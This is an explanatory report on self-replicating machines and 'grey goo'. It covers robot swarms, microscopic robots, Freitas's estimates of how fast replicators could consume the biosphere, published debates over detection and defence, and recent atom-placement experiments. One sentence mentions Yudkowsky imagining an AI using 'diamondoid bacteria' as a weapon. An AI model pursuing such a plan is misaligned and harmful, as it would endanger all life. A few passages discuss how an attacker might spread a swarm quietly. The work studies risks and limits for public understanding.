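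3. A robot on the edge crept around the crowd until it reached the seeds. It calculated its own position from its distances to at least three stationary robots that already had theirs.
4. The robot checked its position against the picture. Once inside the shape, it stopped when it was about to leave again or when it came close to a stationary robot with the same number.

Harvard SEAS's *A Self-Organizing Thousand-Robot Swarm* (2014) describes the full swarm forming two shapes, a five-pointed star and the letter K. Each took about 12 hours, without human intervention. Some robots got stuck, others pushed their neighbors out of place, and slow ones caused traffic jams. Such faults were inevitable with a thousand robots running for hours, so the team had programmed each robot to use its neighbors to detect faults. For example, if a robot's motors were running but its distance from its neighbors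 wasn't changing, it could reset the motors and try again.

The swarm had no leader, but it relied on people for almost everything else, including the picture, the seeds, a smooth table and charged batteries. Popular Science's *1,024 Robots Self-Assemble Into Any Shape You Want* describes the charging rack and the long stick that Rubenstein used to herd the robots. Kilobots could not build more Kilobots, and they could not choose a shape to suit their surroundings, as fire ants do when they form a bridge over water. In National Geographic's *a swarm of a thousand cooperative self organising robots*, Rubenstein said that adapting in this way would take "a whole other level of intelligence", and that roboticists did not really understand how to achieve it.

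### Microscopic robots in 2025

Engineers have since built programmable robots that are almost too small to see. *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (Lassiter, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes one that is 340 micrometres long, 210 wide and 50 thick. Penn Engineering announced it in December 2025 in *Penn and Michigan Create World’s Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots*. It is still enormous compared with a nanobot, with a volume about 3.6 million times that of a cube one micrometre across.

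The robot runs on about 100 nanowatts from its own solar cells. It swims by passing a current through the surrounding liquid. The current moves ions, which drag the liquid with them. At 3 to 5 micrometres per second, the robot takes more than a minute to travel its own length and would cover about 35 centimetres in a day. Its memory holds roughly 500 bits, enough for 32 instructions and 16 small numbers.

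This is enough for the robot to search for warmth. Lassiter and colleagues programmed it to compare each temperature reading with the one before. If the water was getting colder, the robot swam in an arc, and if it was getting warmer, the robot turned on the spot. When they cooled the area around it, the robot explored until it found a warmer place and stayed there. When they reversed the temperature difference, the robot went the other way.

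Light-emitting diodes supplied both the robot's power and its program. The robot needs at least 200 watts of light per square metre, well below full sunlight, so it might get enough power outdoors. However, it cannot get its parts there, and it cannot build a copy of itself. A commercial chip foundry made the circuits, and the researchers then added platinum electrodes and etched the robots free of the silicon in a series of laboratory steps.

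These robots are not yet a swarm in any useful sense. TUN's *World's Smallest Programmable Robots Could Transform Medicine* reports that they travel in coordinated groups, but Lassiter and colleagues normally tested them one at a time. The main exception was a demonstration in which two robots carried out separate instructions. The robots cannot communicate directly with each other. Lassiter and colleagues estimate that the robots they made cost just under a dollar each. The widely reported price of a penny is a projection for mass production.

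Most other machines this small are less independent. According to the *Technology Roadmap of Micro/Nanorobots*, published in June 2025, operators remotely control the movement and assembly of most of them. *Reconfigurable self-assembly of photocatalytic magnetic microrobots for water purification* lists their usual power sources as chemical fuel, light, magnetic fields, and living cells such as algae or sperm. Someone has to supply a magnetic field or a special fuel, and can also remove it.

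### Ants that walk in circles

Following a trail can also kill ants. Army ants are blind and depend on scent, and a group that loses the main column may start following one another in a circle, known as an ant mill. Each lap adds more scent, which makes the circle harder to leave. *Army Ants Trapped by Their Evolutionary History* (Delsuc, 2003) describes how the ants run in a dense circle until they all die of exhaustion.

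The naturalist William Beebe described an ant mill in British Guiana in 1921 that was 365 metres around. Futility Closet's *Round and Round* (2015) quotes his observation that most of the ants were carrying eggs or larvae, as if they were moving to a new home. One lap took two and a half hours and the mill lasted two days, so an ant that survived the whole time would have walked about 19 laps, or 7 kilometres.

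Beebe's ants eventually broke the cycle, although *Futility Closet* claims that this is impossible. According to an account reproduced in the weblog TYWKIWDBI's *A "circular mill" of ants* (2010), many ants died before a few workers strayed from the trail and the rest marched off into the forest.

Every ant that stayed in the circle was following the rule correctly. The rule had stopped working, but the ants couldn't tell because the trail smelled as strong as one leading to food. The survivors lived because a few ants didn't follow the rule well.

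A designer could easily prevent this failure by programming the robot to leave the trail after too many turns in the same direction, and 500 bits of memory would be plenty for counting them. But the designer would have to think of the problem first, as the Harvard team did with stuck motors. An insect-level machine can recover from a failure if its designer foresaw it, or sometimes by luck, but it cannot work out that its rules no longer suit the situation.

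### Tasks that need a plan or a model of an opponent

A machine can do a job with many steps without being able to plan. Von Neumann's constructor can follow a very long description without understanding any of it. A machine needs to plan when nobody has worked out the steps in advance, or when a step fails and it has to find another way to get the same result. A swarm might follow complete instructions for making a chip, if someone could write them. But if it ran out of platinum, it could not find a substitute unless the instructions already specified one.

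Opponents make the problem worse because they can look for situations the rules do not cover. Pest controllers do this to ants with slow-acting poison bait. A forager finds the bait, carries it home and marks the trail, so the rule that normally feeds the colony brings more ants to the poison. To avoid the trap, an ant would have to realize that someone had put the food there to kill it.

Simple rules can imitate some kinds of strategy. Many disease-causing bacteria delay making toxins until chemical signals indicate that enough of them have gathered, which looks like an army waiting for reinforcements. But the bacteria would respond the same way if a doctor had added those signals. Other strategies, such as lying to a guard, bargaining, choosing a moment when the opponent is unprepared, or disabling a new defense before anyone uses it, require some idea of what the opponent knows and is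 likely to do next.

### Food, spread and attack

Insect-level machines would be best at finding food. The microscopic robot can already move towards warmth with less memory than it takes to store this paragraph, and with a suitable sensor it could presumably also follow a chemical. If the machines left trails as ants do, a large group could exploit whatever one member found. Finding material only helps, though, if the machines can use it as they find it. Ants can digest their prey, but a robot made of silicon and platinum would have to refine its food first.

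Spreading takes even less ability, since wind and water can carry small machines a long way. Self-replication is harder, and neither the Kilobots nor the microscopic robots can do it. Bacteria can because they contain all the machinery needed to turn food into more bacteria.

A swarm that can copy itself would also survive most attacks that kill its members at random. It could lose 99 percent of them and regain its old size after seven doublings, if it still had enough food. An attack on a shared weakness, like the bacteriophage in *Prey*, would be far more dangerous, unless some members had evolved resistance. Defenders would have to find such a weakness before the swarm grew too large, and their time to do so would depend mainly on how fast it replicated.

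## How fast a swarm could consume the biosphere

In a passage of *Engines of Creation* that Freitas and Merkle reprint, Drexler estimated that a nanobot could copy itself in about 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium needs in good conditions. He assumed that the replicator had a billion atoms, several times as many as he thought it needed, and that it could place a million atoms per second. In a bottle of suitable chemicals, one replicator would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, and in less than a day its descendants would weigh a ton.

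### 109 doublings

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) applies the same reasoning to the living world. Freitas's smallest plausible replicator has about 70 million atoms and a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. He estimated that all living things have a mass of about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg and are 23 percent carbon. Nanobots made mostly of carbon could therefore reach a total mass of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg before the carbon ran out.

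Suppose each replicator finishes a complete copy before the copy starts work. The population then doubles once every replication time:

M = M₀ × 2^(t/τ)

Here M₀ is the starting mass, t is the elapsed time and τ is the replication time. The final mass is about 7 × 10³², or roughly 2¹⁰⁹, times the starting mass, so one replicator needs about 109 doublings to consume the biosphere.

Freitas's main formula describes continuous growth, which is faster:

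M = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

If every part of a replicator goes to work as soon as it is ready, a half-built copy already helps with the building. The population then multiplies by e, about 2.72, in each replication time, and the swarm could consume the biosphere in only 76 of these periods. Freitas thought designers would usually prefer the simpler method of finishing each copy first.

| Time to make one copy | Total time, continuous growth | Total time, doubling in steps |
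|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 76 seconds | 109 seconds |
| 100 seconds | 2.1 hours | 3 hours |
| 1,000 seconds | 21 hours | 30 hours |
| 3 days | 7 months | 11 months |

Freitas considered 100 seconds a reasonable minimum replication time and one second probably impossible. To copy itself in a second, a nanobot would have to move its arms about 100 times faster, which would produce much more heat, and heat makes precise work unreliable. His example was a tiny force sensor that misreads 0.2 percent of the time at room temperature and 16 percent at 1,000 K. The three-day row reflects a more cautious forecast from *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay from the research organization Forethought that argues from experience curves and biological analogies that nanobots might eventually replicate in a few days or weeks.

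The replication time matters far more than the size of the biosphere. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* uses a later estimate of 550 billion tonnes for the carbon in living things. This is half of Freitas's figure, so the swarm would need just one fewer doubling. The early doublings take up most of the time. A swarm that doubled every 1,000 seconds would take 69 doublings, or 19 hours, to produce a ton of nanobots, and just 11 more hours to consume the rest of the biosphere.

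No real population grows exponentially for long. Freitas and Merkle list what such growth requires: plentiful materials, energy and information, somewhere to put waste, room to move, and a low death rate. On a flat surface, for example, copies soon surround the machines in the middle. Only the machines at the edge can keep building, so the population grows with the square of time instead of exponentially.

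### Wind, sulfur and fuel

A swarm cannot eat what it has not reached. Freitas assumed that nanobots drift with the wind at about 10 metres per second, and estimated the minimum time to cover the Earth as

t = √(A/N) / v

where A is the Earth's surface area, N is the number of evenly spaced release sites and v is the speed. One site gives roughly 30 days. A hundred sites cut this to three days, 10,000 sites to six hours and a million sites to 40 minutes. An accident in one laboratory would therefore spread over weeks, however quickly the machines could copy themselves. An attacker could avoid most of the delay by scattering them from aircraft, as Freitas pointed out.

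He also thought that a nanobot might fly at about 10 metres per second under its own power. That is 4,000 times the speed limit Dyson gave in his review of *Prey* for a machine the size of a red blood cell. By Stokes's law, a sphere one micrometre in radius would need about 8 billion watts per cubic metre of its volume to fly that fast, whereas Freitas gave a million watts per cubic metre as the upper end for living things. It is therefore safer to assume that wind would carry the nanobots.

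Scarce elements could slow the copying. The nanobot parts that Freitas examined contain 3.65 to 7.98 percent sulfur by weight, while the human body, which he used to represent living matter, contains about 0.2 percent. A nanobot would have to process 19 to 41 times its own weight in living matter to find enough sulfur, so he multiplied the replication time by the same factor. A nanobot that could otherwise copy itself in 100 seconds might need up to 68 minutes, and its 109 doublings would then take five days instead of three hours. This would not spare the biosphere, since a machine that consumes up to 41 kilograms of living matter to make one kilogram of itself does more damage per copy. A designer might also find a way to use less sulfur.

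Fuel would be easier to find. Freitas estimated that the living matter on an average square metre of land contains about 100 million joules of usable energy, at least ten times what sunlight delivers there in a day. Burning all of Earth's living matter would use 0.5 percent of the oxygen in the air. However, diamond stores more energy than flesh or wood, so the swarm might have to burn some of its carbon to turn the rest into diamond. Its final mass would then be less than 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg.

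Freitas estimated that natural regrowth could replace between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's biomass each year. A swarm that consumed biomass more slowly than this might never finish.

### The heat limit

Freitas thought waste heat would limit a swarm more than wind or materials would. Building nanobots would release heat, and if too many worked at once, they would boil or burn the biomass they were consuming.

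The Earth's temperature is steady when the planet radiates as much power as it receives. Sunlight supplies about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, and a warm surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. For a nearly black surface the size of the Earth's, the balance is

1.75 × 10¹⁷ + P = 2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴

where P is the swarm's heat output in watts and T is the temperature in kelvins. Without a swarm, T is 281 K, or 8 °C, which is lower than the real average because the formula ignores greenhouse gases. At 285 K, four degrees warmer, the surface radiates an extra 10¹⁶ watts, so this is how much heat the swarm can release. It is about 800 times the world energy consumption in 1998 as given by Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*.

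Next, Freitas estimated how much heat the swarm has to release during its last doubling, when it makes half of all its nanobots. He used Drexler's figure of 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram of product, for designs that make no special effort to save energy, and arrived at about 5 × 10²³ joules. At 10¹⁶ watts, releasing that much heat takes 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. A faster swarm has to release the same heat in less time, so it runs hotter and is easier to detect.

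The table gives Freitas's minimum time for the last doubling at three temperatures and three levels of efficiency.

| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (4 °C of warming) | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (19 °C of warming) | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

The right-hand column uses Drexler's theoretical figure for nearly reversible chemistry, in which each step wastes almost no energy. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it.

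The heat limit also stops exponential growth early. A kilogram of nanobots that copies itself every 100 seconds and uses 100 megajoules per kilogram to do so gives off a million watts. At 300 K, Earth's surface can radiate about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the sun, so the swarm reaches the limit when it weighs 5 × 10¹⁰ kg, or 0.001 percent of the world's biomass. One replicator could produce such a swarm in less than three hours if wind and materials did not limit its growth.

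From then on, the swarm can add only a fixed mass per day, however large it is, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. About 17 doublings remain. The last takes as long as all the earlier ones together, so the total is about twice the time the table gives for the last doubling. Freitas put the total at seven months. His better-known figure of 20 months covers only the last doubling, so the corresponding total would be more than three years.

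The heat budget has a more serious error. Freitas defined the 100 megajoules as heat per kilogram of finished product, but his total of 5 × 10²³ joules applies that figure to the whole biomass, most of which never becomes part of a nanobot. That total is impossible by his own figures, because he calculated elsewhere in the paper that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules. Sunlight cannot make up the difference, because the heat balance already counts all of it. The finished nanobots would weigh 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. The last doubling would produce half of them and release about 6 × 10²² joules, so it would take about ten weeks instead of 20 months. In the 300 K case, it would take less than four weeks instead of seven months.

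The balance also wrongly assumes that the Earth would warm evenly. Freitas calculated that the heat from burning the whole biosphere would warm the oceans and land by only a hundredth of a degree if it spread evenly through them, but would heat the nanobots and their food by about 5,000 degrees if it stayed in them. He roughly estimated that, with a centimetre of still air around it, a swarm that finished in about three hours would be 7,000 degrees hotter than the air beyond that layer, while one that took six months would be only four degrees hotter. A fast swarm would probably burn its surroundings long before the Earth's average temperature rose much.

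### Dust that blocks the sun

Freitas considered "gray dust", airborne replicators that could do enormous harm without eating living things. They would run on sunlight and build themselves entirely from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen taken from the atmosphere.

Smaller machines copy themselves faster because they have more surface area for their weight to collect gas and light. But ultraviolet light breaks chemical bonds, so each machine has to carry a shield. Freitas's best compromise has a radius of 275 nanometres, of which 215 are graphite shielding, and copies itself in about 46 minutes. A cloud that grew continuously from one machine would block 1 percent of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after two days. Growth would then level off because the machines would shade one another. They would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the atmosphere.

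Freitas claimed that vigilant monitoring would allow early detection in every case he examined. Satellites can detect a 1 percent change in sunlight, but for the replicating dust that gives only 3.5 hours of warning. The dust multiplies a hundredfold every 3.5 hours, so an instrument 100 times as sensitive adds only another 3.5 hours. Freitas hoped that improved dust monitors could detect the machines at a hundred-millionth of their final mass, which would give 14 hours. His proposed defense, a fleet of other nanobots dragging a fine net, would take 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once. To give that much warning, monitors would have to detect the dust when there were only about eight grams of it worldwide.

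Three things make the case less alarming. First, the two-day figure ignores the time the dust needs to spread, so it assumes a release from many places at once. Dust from a single site would take weeks to circle the Earth and would form a conspicuous dark cloud on the way. Second, the claim that the dust would block all of the sunlight is exaggerated. Freitas assumed that the sky goes dark when the machines' combined cross-section equals the Earth's surface area, but randomly placed machines overlap, so about 37 percent of the light would still get through at that point. Finally, a few dark days would not kill the biosphere. Freitas argued that defenders could catch up once growth had leveled off, so the world might well survive, though not because of early detection.

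His treatment of machines on the seabed has a similar weakness, because the fraction of carbon a swarm has consumed is a poor guide to how much time remains. He calculated that instruments could detect the machines' heat before they had consumed a billionth of the ocean's carbon. A billionfold increase is only 30 doublings, which would take a little over eight hours at the 1,000 seconds per copy he assumed, unless heat slowed the machines down.

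### Finney's objections and Bradbury's reply

In May 2000 the programmer Hal Finney criticized the paper in an online discussion. Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts and prepared the web version, defended it.

Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, praised the calculations in Freitas's paper but called its 20-month scenario absurd, because it assumes that nobody would notice a swarm eating the whole biosphere. He argued that people would notice the loss of New York even if the Earth had not warmed by more than four degrees. Bradbury (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, agreed that people would notice sooner, but said the paper was only meant to set limits. He also thought it hardly mattered whether the swarm took seven months or 20, because defenders with weapons ready could deploy them in days or weeks, and defenders who had ignored the threat would lose either way.

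Finney's second objection was that the estimate depends on the 100-megajoule figure. Drexler had given that figure for machines whose designers did not care about waste heat, but the designer of a stealthy swarm would care. Plants need only about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. If the machines needed only 10 megajoules, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Bradbury replied that early nanobots would be less efficient than living things, which have had billions of years to improve. He also knew of no evidence that a process could be both fast and efficient, since saving energy generally means working slowly.

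Bradbury's argument is plausible for early machines, but nanobots that copy themselves slowly could still cause a catastrophe within months. If a cool-running nanobot took a day to copy itself, its population would double 109 times in less than four months, and for most of that time there would be too few nanobots to notice. Finney went too far in the other direction when he suggested that the most efficient design might finish in 76 seconds, a figure that assumes one-second copying and ignores heat.

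They disagreed most about whether defenders who detected a swarm could stop it. In a second message, Finney imagined an attacker who spreads billions of seeds before any starts to grow. Bradbury answered that deserts, oceans and the Arctic offer too little food or energy for uniform growth, so satellites would detect local hot spots that defenders could destroy. He also suggested a worldwide network of sensors for gases such as nitrogen oxides, which nanobots would probably release as they digested living matter. Eugene Leitl (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that satellites need a clear line of sight, and that a well-designed swarm would spread quietly before growing aggressively.

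In an unsigned reply in the same discussion, someone pointed out that defenders might destroy a few hundred hot spots but could not deal with billions, and that the swarm's heat output could rise in ten minutes from enough to warm the Earth by 4 °C to enough to warm it to 100 °C. The arithmetic is right, since this takes about five doublings of 100 seconds each. But the air would take about two weeks to heat up that much, even if it lost no heat in the meantime. Bradbury's own last resort was to use nuclear weapons and let survivors in space or in bunkers rebuild the planet, which weakens the case that early detection would be enough.

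Finney found the airborne dust even more worrying, calling it "an amazingly virulent threat." He had little faith in the net, because defenders who missed any of the machines would have to start again. His main hope was that nobody could build a replicator from only four elements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, raised another problem in a message that Bradbury quoted. Freitas had assumed that a single broken chemical bond would disable a machine. That assumption is cautious for showing that a nanobot could work, but not for estimating the fastest one possible. A tougher machine could carry a thinner shield, so it could be smaller and copy itself sooner. Bradbury did not dispute this, and replied with a list of ways to destroy nanobots, including particle beams and propane torches.

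Finney was right that the paper makes a much stronger case that people could detect a swarm than that they could stop it. Bradbury admitted that his replies depend on defenders having prepared in advance.

### Assumed machines and physical limits

Some of these results would hold for any self-replicating machine. Growing from 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg takes 109 doublings. A swarm that drifts on the wind cannot spread faster than the wind, and one that feeds on the biosphere cannot release more energy than its food and the sunlight contain. The extra power the Earth can radiate at a given temperature depends on the planet, not the nanobots.

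The timetables also depend on assumptions about machines that nobody has built. The 1,000 seconds, the 100 megajoules and the sulfur content all come from designs on paper, and the airborne dust would require a chemistry that no one has demonstrated. Freitas's earlier calculation in *Nanomedicine* shows how much such assumptions matter. He supposed that the Earth could tolerate about 10¹⁵ watts of heat from machines and divided this by an assumed 10⁷ watts per cubic metre of active nanobot, which gave a worldwide limit of about 10¹¹ kg. If the nanobots used 100 times as much power, the limit would be 100 times lower.

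A law relating the speed of copying to the heat it produces would remove much of this uncertainty. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) derived a minimum amount of heat for any self-replicator from its growth rate, internal entropy and durability. But in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, Kolchinsky (2024) argues that the usual reading of this result is wrong. England's bound compares copying with its reverse, in which a replicator turns back into its raw materials. Real replicators usually decay into waste by a separate process, and Kolchinsky concludes that no universal relationship ties their growth and decay rates to the heat they produce. If he is right, England's bound cannot replace the 100 megajoules, and the heat limit will remain uncertain until someone can explain how a working nanobot would break down its food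 and build its parts.

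## Whether such a replicator could be built

Nobody has built a machine that could keep to Freitas's timetables. Bacteria prove that a microscopic replicator is possible, but they work in water and consist largely of soft proteins. Drexler had in mind a "dry" nanobot with hard, diamond-like parts. It would do its chemistry in a vacuum and might be too tough for any living thing to digest. Yudkowsky later called such machines "diamondoid bacteria" when he imagined an AI using them as a weapon.

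### The case for dry machines

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents four letters in which Drexler defended his idea against the chemist Richard Smalley. Chemists usually make a substance by mixing ingredients and letting the molecules collide at random. Drexler wanted a tiny arm to carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and press it into place, a method he called mechanosynthesis. Because the arm would bring together only the molecules that should react, it ought to avoid most unwanted reactions.

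The arm has to be stiff, since heat makes everything at this scale shake. The typical wobble of its tip is

wobble = √(k_B T / s)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvins and s is the stiffness, meaning the force it takes to push the tip aside by a given distance. At room temperature, a tip with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighboring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart, so this tip could pick out a single atom. A tip one hundredth as stiff would wobble by 0.2 nanometres and could easily put its cargo in the wrong place. This is the main reason for preferring diamond to protein.

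Small arms would also be fast. If a one-metre arm makes one stroke per second, a one-micrometre arm whose tip moves at the same speed makes a million. Each arm handles parts in proportion to its size, so the small arms would also produce a million times as much for their weight. Drexler claimed that, with suitable molecules, each arm could carry out about a million reactions per second as reliably as a computer flips its switches. He added that the supporting analysis had survived a decade of scientific scrutiny. That is some evidence that the calculations contain no obvious error, but in 2003 nobody had a machine to test them on.

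### Smalley's objections

Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers". He thought that to control a reaction, a machine would have to control all the atoms around it, and that there is no room for that many fingers. He also argued that the fingers would be sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

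Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that grip individual atoms. The arms he proposed would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are already bonded to their neighbors. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in cells, do precise chemistry without such fingers, so such chemistry is possible.

Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes, which the Foresight Institute reported as a concession. He argued that a nanobot that used enzymes would need liquid water, so it could not make silicon crystals, steel, or most other materials of modern technology. It would also have many of the weaknesses of a living cell. Without enzymes, he argued, it would need an area of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries".

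Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells, and that chemical groups fixed next to the reacting molecules could do the job of a solvent or catalyst. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or choose a different product. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but seldom the one you want. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

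This was Smalley's best point, because Drexler could not name a reaction that anyone had carried out in the way he described. But Smalley went too far when he treated the lack of a working strategy as an admission that the idea could not work. He also assumed that only something very like an enzyme, in a liquid, could guide a reaction precisely, which experiments can test.

The dilemma is also a weaker argument against grey goo than against factories. Smalley's argument implies that a nanobot confined to water and enzymes could not build a radio or a laser. But it could still consume a forest, because a runaway replicator only has to make copies of itself.

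### Sticking, heat and catalysts

Water serves many functions inside a cell, and a dry nanobot would lack it. One problem is that small parts stick together. If a part shrinks to a thousandth of its length, its weight falls by a factor of a billion but its surface area by only a million, so the forces between surfaces dominate. Water weakens many of these forces and lets the contents of a cell move past one another. In a vacuum, parts that touch may stick and not separate.

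The vacuum would also be hard to maintain. A replicator has to keep taking in raw material and getting rid of waste, and every transfer could let in stray molecules that react with half-finished parts or jam the machinery. Pumping them out takes energy. The factory Drexler described avoids much of this difficulty because it takes in a purified feedstock, but a nanobot feeding on soil or leaves would have to sort thousands of substances as it took them in.

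Heat spreads too quickly at this scale for many ordinary ways of making things. It crosses a micrometre of water in about seven millionths of a second, so a nanobot could not keep one compartment hot enough to melt metal while the next stayed cool. It would have to add material to a cold surface instead. Metals such as aluminum react with oxygen as soon as they touch air or water, so a nanobot that added aluminum atoms one by one in air or water would end up with aluminum oxide. A designer could have the part built in an oxygen-free chamber and coated afterwards, but the chamber would raise the problem of the vacuum again.

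The most serious objection is that mechanical arms can't replace enzymes as catalysts. An arm can hold two molecules in the right position, but many reactions also have to get over an energy barrier. Enzymes lower the barrier, partly by changing shape as they grip a molecule. They also use shape changes to make a reaction that releases energy drive one that needs it. A rigid tool can't change shape like this, and a flexible tool that could would move around so much at room temperature that the stiff arm holding it would lose its precision. If a nanobot needs enzymes anyway, it also needs the machinery that makes them, and the arms become a burdensome addition to an ordinary cell.

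The obvious reply is that an arm can push a molecule over an energy barrier that it would otherwise need a catalyst to cross. But this would have to work for enough reactions to build a complete machine, which again raises Smalley's question about the length of the list.

The molecules that could add carbon to diamond at low temperatures would react with almost anything else they touched, and no known method removes the carbon without high temperatures. So a nanobot with a diamond shell could not easily open or reshape the shell to let a copy out.

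Drexler's nanobots would also need a way to control their arms, and he proposed tiny mechanical computers in which sliding rods block or release one another. One later calculation, using his figures for friction, suggests that heat would shift a rod by about 0.7 nanometres in each cycle, which is about as far as it can move without causing an error. That would be a flaw in an important component, although a different design might not have it.

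Together, these objections make the machine in *Engines of Creation* look very difficult to build, and they show that people who treat it as a routine engineering project have not understood the chemistry. But they don't prove that it is physically impossible. One unsolvable problem is enough to rule out a particular design, while showing that no dry replicator is possible would require ruling out every design, including those that change several things at once. For example, a nanobot could use wet chemistry to digest its food and dry chemistry to make a few special parts.

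### Placing atoms by machine, 1990 to 2026

Experiments in mechanosynthesis began with moving atoms sideways. In 1990, researchers at IBM arranged xenon atoms into the company's initials using a scanning tunneling microscope, which senses a surface through a tiny electric current between the surface and a sharp tip. In 2003, a group in Japan used only mechanical force to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put them back.

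Freitas and Ralph Merkle then helped to organize the Nanofactory Collaboration, which aimed to build diamond structures in this way. It planned to demonstrate the basic reaction, use it to build complex parts, run many tools in parallel by 2023 and sell working factories by 2030. Nearly all of its output was theoretical. In one simulated reaction, a tool with a pair of carbon atoms at its tip touched a diamond surface and then pulled away. The pair bonded easily with the surface, but when the tool withdrew, the pair could either stay behind or leave with it. In the first simulations, the better of two designs failed four times out of five. A later simulation predicted success every time. The calculations also showed that two tools would fuse if their tips met, which is a problem for a factory that needs enormous numbers of them.

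Only one experimental group joined, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty had criticized Drexler's proposals but thought they deserved a test. His group spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few poor images of its surface. On silicon, an experimenter can repair a damaged microscope tip by pressing it gently into the sample. Diamond is too hard for this, so the group had to move the tip to a metal surface, repair it there and bring it back. They switched to silicon and flipped pairs of atoms back and forth by force alone. As late as 2023, Moriarty pointed out that nobody had used this kind of microscope to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure.

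The strongest results so far come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose research team includes Freitas and Merkle. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon. They turned the usual microscope around. The part that normally carries a sharp tip carried a flat silicon chip, which served as the building site, and the tools were molecules standing upright on a second silicon surface. Each tool was a small diamond-like cage with three legs, a germanium atom at the top and a pair of carbon atoms attached to the germanium. An iodine atom capped the carbon until the team needed it. They placed each pair as follows:

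1. They knocked two hydrogen atoms off the hydrogen-coated chip, which left two reactive silicon atoms.
2. They removed the iodine cap from a tool by raising the voltage, well away from the site.
3. They lined the tool up with the site, set the voltage to zero and moved the chip towards the tool. After each attempt they took a new image, and if nothing had happened they went 50 trillionths of a metre deeper.
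4. When the carbon had bonded to the silicon, they pulled the chip away. The bond between carbon and germanium broke, and the carbon pair stayed on the chip.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. The team placed nine pairs in an X and added second pairs to existing ones to make chains of four carbon atoms. The hardest step they reported, completing two such chains side by side, succeeded in 27 of 32 attempts.

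Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used similar tools to remove atoms. When they replaced the germanium in the tool with carbon, the tool kept its carbon pair and pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. This happened in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, and they used the tool to cut an L-shaped pattern by removing about ten atoms. Success in all 100 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate as low as 96 percent.

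These experiments refute the strong version of Smalley's claim. The reactions took place in a vacuum with no enzyme and no fingers, and Cowie and colleagues calculate that the mechanical motion supplied the energy to overcome every barrier. Their calculations were much less useful for predicting which bond would break, because the two candidates differed in strength by only about 1 percent, and the one that looked slightly stronger usually broke. The list of reliable reactions has grown but is still short, and none of these reactions builds diamond.

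Current techniques are also very far from building a replicator. Freitas's smallest design has about 70 million atoms. A machine placing them two at a time would need 35 million steps, and to have an even chance of making no mistakes, it could fail only about once in 50 million steps. Cowie and colleagues failed about once in 15. At that rate, only about one in a thousand attempts at a 100-step structure would be free of errors. Correcting mistakes would help, and Blue and colleagues once removed a stray silicon atom. But each tool is used only once, the microscope is millions of times larger than anything it builds, and people supply every part.

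The photographs and the counts of failures make the results believable, but another laboratory still needs to repeat them. Both papers are preprints, and the underlying data are not public. Blue and colleagues all work or have worked for the company, which holds patents and wants to sell the technology.

### Factories in place of free-living nanobots

Drexler had stopped proposing swarms of free-floating assemblers long before his argument with Smalley. Freitas and Merkle describe the factory he designed in 1992, which would take in a solution of small organic molecules and pass the resulting parts through ten stages of machinery, each larger than the one before. It would make an object weighing about a kilogram every hour.

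In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and Drexler developed the safety argument that building things from molecules would not require a robot that can survive by itself. An arm inside a factory would depend on the factory for power, instructions and material, so it would do nothing if removed. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths*, even the early machines used to develop such a factory would be tools that could not operate by themselves.

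Factories could still multiply. Suppose one weighed 10 kilograms and could make its own weight in ten hours. After 20 doublings, or a little over eight days, there would be a million of them. But their owners would have had to supply at least 10,000 tonnes of purified chemicals, and growth would stop when they ran out. This is why the authors could describe exponential growth as safe. They worried much more that someone would use the factories to make ordinary weapons in huge quantities.

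To turn this machinery into grey goo, someone would have to add a good deal. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes a list from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology of five capabilities that would have to fit into one tiny package:

- mobility, to travel through the environment;
- a shell, to keep out ultraviolet light and unwanted chemicals;
- control, meaning a full set of blueprints and a computer to follow them;
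- metabolism, to break down whatever it finds into simple ingredients;
- fabrication, to build those ingredients into new machines.

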